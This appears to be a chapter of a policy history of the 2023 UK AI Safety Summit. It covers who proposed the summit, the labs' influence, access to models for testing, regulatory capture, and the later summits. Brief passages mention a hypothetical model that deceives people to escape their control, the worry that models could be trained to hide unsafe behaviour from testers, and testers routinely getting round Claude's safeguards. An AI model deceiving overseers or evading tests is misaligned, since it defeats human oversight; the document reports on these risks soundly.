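Hinton was another source of alarm. Someone at his meeting with Burghart told Dunn that Hinton pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and that nobody thought Trump was superintelligent. This raised the question of what a superintelligence on Twitter might get people to do. Hinton's example made the danger easier for a politician to imagine. Until then, according to a former official, the government had mainly worried about chatbots launching nuclear weapons, as in *Terminator 2*.

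The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed AI when they met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. They agreed to start the Hiroshima AI process, a series of talks between their ministers about generative AI. Sunak spoke to Biden about AI there, and his G7 allies all said they wanted a shared approach. He met the lab leaders three days after the Hiroshima summit ended.

The G7 summit in Hiroshima probably made a British summit easier to propose, because Sunak knew that his main allies would not think the subject eccentric. But it also made one less necessary if the aim was only to get governments talking about AI, because the G7, which includes the United States, now had a process and a timetable for that. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in October that Sunak had chosen to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such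 as the G7. This suggests that the government was looking for a gap to fill, which supports the idea that it wanted a role for Britain.

The general alarm about AI has the opposite weakness from the search for a role. It explains why leaders wanted to act in 2023, but not why Britain was the only G7 government to call a global summit on AI safety that spring. Leaders in Washington, Brussels, Paris and Tokyo were alarmed too. The European Parliament added rules on general-purpose AI to its draft law in June, and Biden signed an executive order in October.

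The labs also caused much of the alarm through their ordinary business. OpenAI may have done more to bring about the summit by releasing ChatGPT than by anything Altman told a politician. If so, the company helped cause the summit, but that doesn't show its lobbying succeeded.

### What each group asked for, and what it got

When a government does what a lobby wanted, political scientists have to work out whether the lobby influenced the decision. One method, called preference attainment, is to compare what each group asked for with what the government did. The closer the match, the more influence the group may have had.

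| Who asked | What they asked for | What the government announced on 7 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords committee, 2018 | A global AI summit in London by the end of 2019 | A global summit in Britain, four years late and on a different subject |
| Signatories of the pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training the largest models | No halt |
| Anthropic, April 2023 | More money for an American measurement agency | Nothing relevant |
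| Darren Jones, April 2023 | Talks between countries, if possible including China, on testing advanced AI | A summit on evaluating and monitoring AI's risks, with China's attendance undecided |
| Altman, May 2023 | Licensing, and eventually an international agency | No agency |
| Conservative MPs, May 2023 | An annual international summit | One summit, with no promise of another |

By this measure the parliamentarians did much better than the labs. Hassabis isn't in the table because he made no public requests to governments that spring.

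Altman may have come closer to success than the table suggests. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), Sunak went to Washington hoping to create a global regulator based in Britain, similar to the watchdog in the Wilson Center's note. So an idea like Altman's was still in circulation on the day of the announcement. But Marcus had proposed an agency before Altman did, and Sunak did not secure a regulator on the trip.

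Preference attainment has well-known problems. A group can get what it wants simply because the government was going to do it anyway. The method also misses requests made in private, which is a serious gap here because the lab leaders had private meetings while the Lords published a report. And some lobbyists ask for more than they expect to get, so Altman might have argued for an international agency and been delighted with a summit.

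### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing can help with some of these problems. Researchers break an explanation into steps and look for the evidence each step should have left, rather than comparing only the request and the result. For example, if the lab leaders persuaded Sunak, at least one of them must have wanted a summit and told him or his staff so before he made up his mind, and this must have changed what he did.

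Some traces are worth more than others. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave the most useful types names that have stuck:

- A hoop test looks for evidence that an explanation must have. A murder suspect has to have been in town on the night of the crime. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but being in town doesn't make him guilty.
- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way, such as the suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun. Finding it nearly proves the case, but plenty of murderers get rid of the gun, so failing to find it proves little.

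Hoop-test evidence is almost certain to exist if an explanation is true, while smoking-gun evidence is almost certain not to exist if the explanation is false. Most real evidence meets neither standard, and Van Evera called the weakest kind a straw in the wind.

All four explanations of the summit pass their basic hoop tests. The labs had met Sunak before he announced the summit. The government had said in March that it wanted to lead the global conversation on AI. Parliamentarians had proposed international talks. Public alarm had risen before Sunak changed his tone. If any of these had been false, the corresponding explanation would be much less plausible.

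Hoop tests do rule out some narrower stories:

- The Downing Street meeting did not introduce Sunak to the idea of coordinating with other countries, given what he had already said at the G7.
- The public release of the extinction statement did not start his search for an international response. It came out on 30 May, four days after the Guardian reported that he was pressing allies for an agreement and three days after Churchill reported the pressure from MPs. It may still have helped him decide on a summit.
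- The wish for a role after Brexit wasn't enough by itself, because May's government had the same wish and didn't take up the Lords' proposal.
- The general alarm wasn't enough by itself either, because other governments were alarmed and held no summit.

The last two points need qualifying. The alarm may have been stronger in London than elsewhere, given DeepMind's presence and Hinton's meetings with ministers. Theresa May was also busy negotiating Brexit and had little time for AI summits. Still, Sunak had both the motive and the alarm in the spring of 2023, while earlier British governments lacked the alarm and other G7 governments, though alarmed, lacked the same motive.

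No conclusive evidence has emerged of who first proposed the summit. For the labs, such evidence might be an April email from Hassabis suggesting a summit, with a reply from Downing Street calling it a new idea. For the advisers, it might be a memo by de Zoete or Rajkumar, written before the lab leaders' visit, that proposed a summit. The absence of such documents means little, because British governments normally keep their internal papers closed for about 20 years.

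The closest thing to proof that the lab leaders gave Sunak the idea is Ritchie and colleagues' sentence about them arguing for a British-led summit. But that would be unsurprising even if the idea had not come from them. If TIME is right that Sunak told them about his plan, one would expect three guests in the cabinet room to support it. Stronger evidence would have to show that they suggested a summit before Sunak did. Rajkumar's claim to have created the summit has the same weakness, since he could have written it whether he had proposed the event or only organised it.

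### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is useful for evidence like Churchill's report, which offers some support but is far from proof. The numbers below are assumptions to illustrate the method, not estimates from data.

One view is that Conservative MPs or advisers in Westminster were already discussing the idea of a British summit among themselves before 24 May. Suppose a historian thinks this is as likely as not before reading the Daily Mail. Suppose also that a story like Churchill's had a 30% chance of appearing that week if they were discussing the idea, and a 10% chance if they weren't. The story is then three times as likely if the view is true.

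Now imagine 200 versions of that spring. In 100 of them the idea was current, and the story appears in 30. In the other 100 it wasn't, and the story appears in 10. The story appears in 40 versions altogether, and in 30 of those the idea was current. So the historian should now put the probability at 30 out of 40, or 75%. As a formula:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

Only the ratio between the 30% and the 10% matters. With 60% and 20%, the answer would be the same.

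A ratio of three may be too high. Churchill's story appeared three days after the lab leaders' visit, and Downing Street may have encouraged it to make Sunak's plan look like a response to popular demand. If so, the story could easily have appeared even if no MP had thought of a summit a week earlier. A ratio of one and a half would raise the probability from 50% to only 60%. The result also depends on the starting probability. A historian who began at 25% would end at 50% with a ratio of three.

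Jones's request in late April is useful extra evidence because it came before the visit and Downing Street was not involved. If the request was twice as likely with the idea circulating in Westminster as without it, and was independent of Churchill's story, the historian could multiply the two ratios. The odds would then be six to one, a probability of about 86%. But the request and the story may not be independent, because Jones and the Conservative MPs could all have been reacting to the same newspaper coverage.

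The 75% is the probability that people in Westminster were discussing a summit, not that Sunak took the idea from them. If any such discussions had an even chance of giving him the idea, the probability that it came from Westminster would be 37.5%.

### The best fit

The general alarm and the search for a British role together fit the facts best. The alarm explains why Sunak acted in 2023 and why he talked about danger. The wish for a role explains why he wanted an event in Britain when he could have worked through the G7. Both explanations rest mainly on public statements from the time, which makes them more reliable than those based on what people said a year or more later about private meetings.

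It's much less clear who first suggested a summit. The evidence points slightly more to Westminster than to the labs, because a Lords committee had publicly proposed one and Jones had asked for something close to it, whereas the case for the lab leaders depends on one secondhand sentence. But Sunak or someone on his staff could also have thought of it independently. Governments usually hold summits when they want to be seen leading on an international problem, and Sunak needed something to take to Washington.

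The lab leaders' influence probably came earlier and was less specific. If Dunn is right, their companies' warnings reached Downing Street through de Zoete, and Altman followed up with the voice imitation, well before anyone is known to have discussed a summit with Sunak. Others were warning him too, and Hinton and the pause letter might have had the same effect without the lab leaders. Still, there is decent evidence that they helped convince Sunak that AI was dangerous, but very little that they told him to hold a summit about it.

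## Did the labs shape what the summit was about?

The labs could have influenced the summit's subject even if they did not give Sunak the idea of holding one. Officials had almost five months between the announcement and the opening at Bletchley to decide what the guests would discuss. For much of that time they were also negotiating with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic over access to their models, so the government wanted something from the companies while it was setting the agenda.

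### How the subject narrowed

In June the subject was still broad. The UK government announced that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", which made frontier AI one topic among several. On 4 September the UK government said the focus would be on risks that the most powerful systems created or made significantly worse, such as giving more people access to information that could undermine biosecurity. It also published five objectives for the summit:

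- agree on what the risks of frontier AI are and why governments need to act
- start a process for countries to keep working together on frontier safety
- work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer
- find areas for joint research, including ways to test models and new standards
- show how safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good

None of the five objectives calls for a new law. Officials published them in the same week that Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black began formal talks with other countries and some of the labs, and a week after Michelle Donelan met civil society organisations. The government said it had already consulted outsiders but didn't name them, so it's unclear whether the labs commented on the objectives before publication.

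Later in September officials narrowed the focus again. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, they picked out two kinds of danger. One was misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which advanced systems might act against the values and intentions of the people who built them. Officials acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate large numbers of jobs, but they thought existing international talks and national policies were better places to deal with those problems.

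Joe White, the technology envoy, gave the same reason just before the summit, saying that Sunak did not want to duplicate the G7's work, according to ITPro Today. Officials had already written in September that the summit should not duplicate other efforts, so White did not invent this reason after critics attacked the agenda.

His wish to avoid the G7's subjects helps explain what the government left out, but it doesn't by itself explain why the government included human extinction. Britain didn't entirely avoid the G7's subjects, either. Two days before the summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies building AI, and one session at Bletchley was about what those companies should do.

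The labs liked this agenda. Hassabis said that understanding the long-term risk from superintelligent AI mattered as much as reducing near-term risks such as bias, and that it would be foolish to put off discussing it until such systems were about to arrive. But there is no public record of a lab asking for the agenda, and Hinton and Bengio were giving ministers and the public the same warning. The labs' influence on the summit's vocabulary is easier to trace.

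### The word "frontier"

In October, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, complained that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. As evidence, he noted that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* also credited OpenAI, and traced the term to a white paper of 6 July 2023.

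The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the July white paper. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, cites its use in a March 2018 China Daily report about the plans of China's science minister. There it meant advanced research, with no suggestion of danger. British officials were also using it before the white paper came out. They called the three companies "frontier AI labs" in the June announcement, and Sunak spoke of "the frontier labs" at London Tech Week five days later. They can't have got the word from the white paper, though they may have picked it up from the companies that spring.

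What the paper did provide was a definition. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included a model that helps a non-expert make a new biological weapon and one that deceives people in order to escape their control. The word "could" matters, because they wanted safeguards to apply before anyone knew whether a particular model had such abilities. They gave three reasons why these models were hard to regulate:

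- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them.
- Once a model is in wide use, it is difficult to stop people from doing harm with it.
- Models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so calling it OpenAI's paper is misleading. Markus Anderljung, one of the two corresponding authors, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and most of the others came from universities and think tanks. The paper states that the authors' employers did not necessarily endorse it. Still, lab staff had a large part in it. Two of the six main authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, one of the two from OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute.

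The government borrowed the definition almost word for word when it renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its explanation of the new name closely matched a 10 July post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, as Making Science Public noted. Anderljung had written the post with two other academics, neither from a lab.

For the summit, officials used a different definition, which they said built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". It resembles one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up in July. The companies defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Officials changed this to models that "match or exceed" the best then available.

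The change mattered because the companies' definition excluded every model they were already selling, while the government's included GPT-4. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI and society, had objected in July that "frontier model" was a "moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. He was right about the companies' definition, but the government's partly met his objection.

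Officials were also selective in what they took from the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted official safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report their work, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They also wanted governments to deal urgently with the harms of existing AI. Britain adopted their vocabulary and their interest in testing, but none of the legal duties. If the labs' employees influenced the government through this paper, ministers adopted the parts that placed the least burden on the labs.

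### "Early or priority access"

The labs also had something that the government badly wanted. On 12 June Sunak told London Tech Week that all three had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME traces the promise to the Downing Street meeting. When Sunak announced it, a small team in Downing Street had negotiated those words with the labs but had not settled the technical details, and was still trying to work out what they meant. There were several possibilities:

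- The labs could hand over the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. With the weights, researchers can examine a model from the inside as well as asking it questions.
- The government could run the models on its own secure computers. Its testers could then ask about nuclear secrets or biological weapons without showing classified information to a company.
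- Testers could connect to a model on the lab's computers. This was the safest arrangement for the lab, but its employees might be able to watch the tests.

The government asked for the labs' model weights, and the labs refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights, their most valuable property, from theft. If they gave them to Britain, other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for them too. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat window. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. According to TIME, they decided that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more than pressing them and perhaps losing all access.

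Clifford gave MPs a milder version a week after the summit. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the government had not asked for full weights "at this stage" because it didn't need them. He said testers needed a model in the form the public would get, so a chatbot could be tested as a chatbot, but a model that anyone could download needed much fuller testing. His claim that the government had not asked is hard to reconcile with TIME's report that officials had requested the weights and been refused. Clifford had joined the technology department only at the end of August, so he may not have known about the earlier request, or he may have meant only the talks then under way.

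The labs and the government still had to agree on who could see the tests. Some researchers worried that a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass by hiding unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests on their computers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, testers would not type classified information into the models.

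Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained to TIME how they could manage without it. A tester can ask the model for help with an experiment on a harmless virus, and if it gives detailed expert advice, it could probably do the same for a dangerous one. Clifford called the arrangement "logging-free access" and told MPs that it also stopped the labs from using the government's questions in future versions of their models.

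On 8 November, almost five months after Sunak had announced the promise, Clifford said the detailed agreements with the three labs were still being negotiated because they involved so many commercial and security secrets. In his closing speech at Bletchley, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that until then only the companies that made new models had tested them for safety. He was exaggerating slightly, since OpenAI had paid a few outside contractors to help test GPT-4. But it was an odd thing to say if the June promise had already given his officials new models to test.

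### The testing agreement of 2 November

On the summit's second day Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before their release. The governments were Britain, the other six members of the G7, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. Nine companies took part, by Clifford's count. Seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain added Mistral, a young French company that favoured open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but was not part of this agreement. Clifford said this was because Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and the tests depended on security cooperation between allies.

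Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments in testing. Companies don't know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. They were also under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 while it had no serious rival in chatbots, and he doubted it would feel able to wait that long again.

The UK government's published text, *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker than Sunak's description of it. The companies and governments "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to do so. No company promised to hand over a particular model, delay a release or fix what the testers found. Clifford told MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

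The text also gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models were American, so on a strict reading this put the United States in charge of testing them, although other governments kept the right to protect their own citizens. Britain would still depend on its separate arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

It wasn't obvious how much the agreement added to what Sunak had announced in June. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak didn't explain the difference. The clearest difference was that participation grew from three labs and one government to nine companies and 10 governments plus the EU. The other was that the companies had now accepted the principle in public. The UK government called this a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for deciding whether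 their models were safe, which is a fair description of the principle, although in practice a company could still release whatever it liked.

### What became of the access

The promise did lead to tests. By January 2025, TIME reported, the AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute found no significant new dangers in Gemini Ultra. British and American officials jointly tested a version of Claude and found they could routinely get round its safeguards. But the institute often kept secret both its results and whether companies had acted on them. It could not certify that a model was safe, because the science of testing wasn't good enough to rule out every danger. Irving said some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the labs, and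 that the institute might ask for weights again.

As well as weapons and cyberattacks, the institute's tests covered how well models could act as agents, carrying out a series of actions on their own, and whether they could manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour. The version of Claude in the joint tests did better than any model the institute had previously tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. In May 2024 the institute released an open-source model-testing tool that became popular with businesses and other governments.

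The American AI Safety Institute followed in August 2024, signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. TIME suggested that the American institute might be better placed than the British one to secure access on its own, though Donald Trump's election had made its future uncertain.

The British institute was also working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. But Britain had no such regulation, and the institute had no legal power to make a lab act on its findings or to stop it from releasing a model. Even so, a public body could now check for itself how dangerous some new models were, a considerable improvement on 2023, when officials were still arguing about whether the labs could watch them work.

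### Was it capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or policy come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo at the summit that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She feared that if companies set the tone, even new regulation would protect the biggest of them.

She and other critics argue that ministers have limited time, and that if they spend it on machines that might one day escape human control, they have less for software that is already hurting people. Noel Sharkey, a retired professor of AI at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat. He was worried about inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Stilgoe wanted the summit to consider election misinformation, deepfake abuse, privacy and workers' rights. Rules on these issues would affect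 products that companies were already selling, while discussing future models would cost them little for now.

The government said it was dealing with these harms elsewhere, mainly through its white paper. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". This was a good point, because moving a problem to another forum helps only if somebody there will act on it. Dragoș Tudorache of the European Parliament thought it made no sense for Sunak to warn of grave risks and then do nothing about them. Allan Nixon, a former special adviser to the prime minister, also thought the agenda was too narrow, so the criticism didn't come only from people who distrusted the government or the industry.

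These critics were making several claims at once, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The plan in September largely pushed present harms aside, but the event did so less. A discussion paper published in October covered harms to society as well as misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. On the first day of the summit, one of the four sessions on risks was about AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had complained just before the summit that AI was already causing problems, chaired it. Her group concluded that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023),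 a summary of the sessions.

The government's own testers also gave a presentation on bias, showing that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. Clifford told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk, and he rejected reports that the summit had excluded it.

Kak thought the scope had widened late in the preparations, which she welcomed, and the government's documents support her account. The critics probably deserve some credit for this. The White House was also more interested than Sunak in bias and lost jobs, and Vice President Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited, though some delegates still complained that the guest list was too British and American. If the labs wanted to keep present harms off the agenda, they failed, but the other three sessions on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, so extreme danger remained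 the main subject.

The dates suggest that the summit didn't displace binding rules. The British government had decided against new AI laws in March, before most of the public warnings and more than two months before it announced a summit. The summit also didn't stop other governments. Two days before it opened, Biden signed an order requiring companies to tell the American government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. The EU carried on with its AI Act.

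A weaker claim is more convincing. The summit may have made it easier for Britain to go on without an AI law, because ministers could point to it as proof that they were taking AI seriously. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of its legislative programme that November. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the committee that a bill wasn't necessary because there was no evidence yet that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

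Greg Clark, the committee's chairman, suspected that Britain was falling behind on everyday harms. He pointed out that a government scheme for public bodies to explain how they used algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in more than a year. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history in 2025.

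The companies influenced the summit's vocabulary, but several of its conclusions were awkward for them. In a session that Donelan chaired, participants agreed that companies' own safety policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". The group on loss of control thought that stricter limits on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. In March, Altman and Hassabis had refused to support a pause.

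Officials didn't take the companies' word on safety, either. Before the summit, Clifford wrote in The House that the firms could not be left to "mark their own homework", and Sunak used the same phrase at his closing press conference. That was easy to say, but the government also spent £100 million on people who could check the companies' work. A government that the labs had completely captured would have been unlikely to do that.

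**There is strong evidence that the companies got a good deal.** They accepted tests that no British law required, even though testing can delay a release, reveal embarrassing faults and expose secrets. But government experts knew about biological and cyber threats that the companies couldn't study properly themselves, and a voluntary arrangement gave ministers less reason to impose a compulsory one. Open-source developers complained instead that tight controls on releasing models would leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies.

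The dispute over weights is the clearest sign that the labs had more power than the government. The labs refused the government's request, and officials had no legal way to insist. Irving told TIME more than a year later that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". That is a conflict of interest for a body meant to judge the labs' products. But it came mainly from the government's decision not to legislate, made before Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to Downing Street together. The three labs benefited from that decision, though Altman had publicly asked for something stricter.

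## Why did one summit become a series?

In June 2023 the government promised only one summit. Public alarm and Sunak's wish for a British role may explain why it took place, but not why South Korea, France, India and Switzerland each agreed to host another.

In her opening remarks at Bletchley on 1 November, Michelle Donelan announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France the one after that in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). Both countries must have agreed beforehand, so the idea of holding further summits predated the discussions at Bletchley.

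There seems to be no public record of when Britain first approached the hosts of the later summits. Officials were thinking about a follow-up by early September, when they made continuing international cooperation one of the summit's five objectives. The hosts were still not publicly known in late October. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment published by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House six days before the summit, treated finding the next host as a test that Britain had yet to pass.

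### Why six months?

Matt Clifford explained the timetable to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after Bletchley. Ministers from the 28 countries at the summit had agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Governments would nominate the experts, mostly academics without big commercial interests. Clifford compared the report, with some hesitation, to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

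Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked whether a report that 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford replied that this was why Britain had pushed to hold the next summit after six months instead of 12, which he called "a bit of a coup". A spring meeting would also come just before the labs' next models, which he expected in the summer of 2024.

The report probably made a second summit easier to justify, because the governments that had commissioned it would need to meet to receive it. Clifford also wanted to use the later meetings to check whether the promised testing of new models had happened. He listed the two future summits among Bletchley's main results, though he admitted this might sound facetious.

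Bell then asked whether the next summits would be about safety or about AI more widely. Clifford said that was up to the hosts, but that Britain had pitched the event to them and they had accepted it "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit". Emran Mian, the civil servant beside him, added that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by going first.

Britain could not hold later hosts to its plans for the summits. The Bletchley declaration was not a treaty, and the summits had no permanent staff, membership rules or fixed agenda. South Korea and France could each choose their own guests and topics, whatever they had accepted in private.

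### From safety to action and impact

The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit* described South Korea's initial plan for a "mini summit" by video conference, co-hosted with Britain, to follow up on Bletchley and prepare for the summit in France. By May 2024 the plan had grown into a two-day event, with leaders meeting online and ministers meeting in Seoul.

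The hosts left the word "safety" out of the AI Seoul Summit's name. The leaders' session was titled "Building upon the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Innovation and inclusivity had become themes alongside safety. Donelan still described the results as the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

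She had some grounds for this. Bengio's panel presented an interim report, and 16 companies, including at least one from China, promised to identify and manage the risks of their most advanced models. By then, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own safety institutes, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual.

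France changed much more, naming its event the AI Action Summit and concentrating on innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who went to Paris in February 2025, described the result in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Other organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and companies' safety plans in hotels around the city. The summit's organisers put the discussion of Bengio's finished report in a back room, and an opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

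"I am not here to talk about AI safety," JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain, which had started the series at Bletchley less than 16 months earlier, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

British priorities were changing too. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa argued that Britain was turning away from safety to align itself with Washington. The new name at least suggests that Britain, like later summit hosts, had come to prefer other terms to "safety".

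India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Bletchley had been a closed meeting, but India admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted in its own *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI, and that companies' voluntary commitments focused much less on severe risks than those made in Seoul.

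The United States signed this time. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that India delayed the statement by a day to collect as many signatures as possible. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings took the signature as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation. The United States may also have signed because the text required so little. But the Paris statement had required little too, and observers attributed America's refusal to sign it partly to its language on diversity and inclusivity, so dropping safety was not enough to win American support.

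Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 one. In its *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported speculation that the Geneva summit would be in July. If so, the gaps between summits will have grown from just over six months before Seoul to almost nine before Paris, 12 before New Delhi and about 17 before Geneva. Clifford wanted to meet often because the models were improving quickly, and they still are.

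In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of "AI safety" that focused on existential threats, but still called Paris a missed opportunity for global governance. Dario Amodei also called it a "missed opportunity", but he thought it had paid too little attention to the risks of very powerful AI.

### What the hosts wanted

South Korea wanted a bigger part in writing the rules for AI. Its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the country would do its utmost to become "the center of international discussions on AI norms". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that on Bletchley's first day he had called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, a more permanent institution than anything Britain had proposed. South Korea had also co-hosted a summit on military AI with the Netherlands earlier in 2023, which may have made it an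 easy partner to recruit.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how Emmanuel Macron wanted to present France as Europe's leader in AI. At the summit, he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Euronews (2025) contrasted this with the British and Korean summits and reported that France had made clear it was "open for business".

India's ministers similarly wanted recognition as a global leader in responsible AI, and they also wanted the benefits to reach the "last person" in society, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). India also cared about sovereignty over AI, meaning the ability to build the technology itself. France used the same word to mean not depending on a few powerful technology companies, while the United States meant that other countries should adopt American systems and control them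 locally, as IAPS explained.

Even Bengio, who led the scientific report on AI's dangers, talked about dependence in New Delhi. He said that countries that could not trust a partner should prepare a "Plan B", and that no single country should be able to use AI to dominate others, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Most governments at the summit had no frontier lab, so they had reason to worry about who controlled the models as well as what the models might do.

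Switzerland has said less about its reasons. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford research group, recommended neutral venues because progress depended on the major AI powers attending, and Switzerland fits that recommendation. TIME reported that China was almost absent from the New Delhi summit. India is China's strategic rival, and the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

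TIME also observed that the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs and advertisements for the host as diplomacy. This probably best explains why the series continued. A host gets presidents, prime ministers and the heads of the richest technology companies in one place for several days, and it chooses the theme. Sunak had wanted much the same for Britain. His theme was safety, but the next host did not have to keep it. Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's main focus largely followed the host's national priorities.

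International summits usually grow out of an institution. Governments signed a climate treaty and set up a secretariat, which then organised the annual COP conferences. Velasco and colleagues pointed out that the AI summits began before any such institution existed. This made them easy to start and hand over, since nobody had to negotiate a budget or powers, but it also meant that nobody was responsible for keeping them on their original subject.

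Prestige was only part of the reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the relationships and trust formed around Bletchley arguably mattered as much as the formal commitments. Many of the digital policy ministers, diplomats, scientists and executives there were meeting for the first time. Some were the first in their countries to hold such jobs, and they would have had good reasons to meet again.

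### Did the developers press for more summits?

No lab leader is on record asking for a second summit before Donelan announced it. Someone from a lab may have suggested one privately, but Clifford described the push for an early follow-up as Britain's own, and his reasons concerned the scientific report.

The clearest public support from a lab came later, in May 2024, when Google DeepMind's Tom Lue argued for a "regular forum" on AI governance. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Lue (2024) wanted the summits to keep "a unique focus on frontier safety" so that they would not duplicate other international work. He also proposed giving Bengio's report permanent status, loosely modelled on the IPCC.

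DeepMind had a commercial interest in this as well. Lue warned against a patchwork of national testing systems, and a company that sells its models worldwide would rather pass one set of tests than a dozen. But South Korea and France had agreed to host more than six months before he wrote, so his article can't have influenced their decisions.

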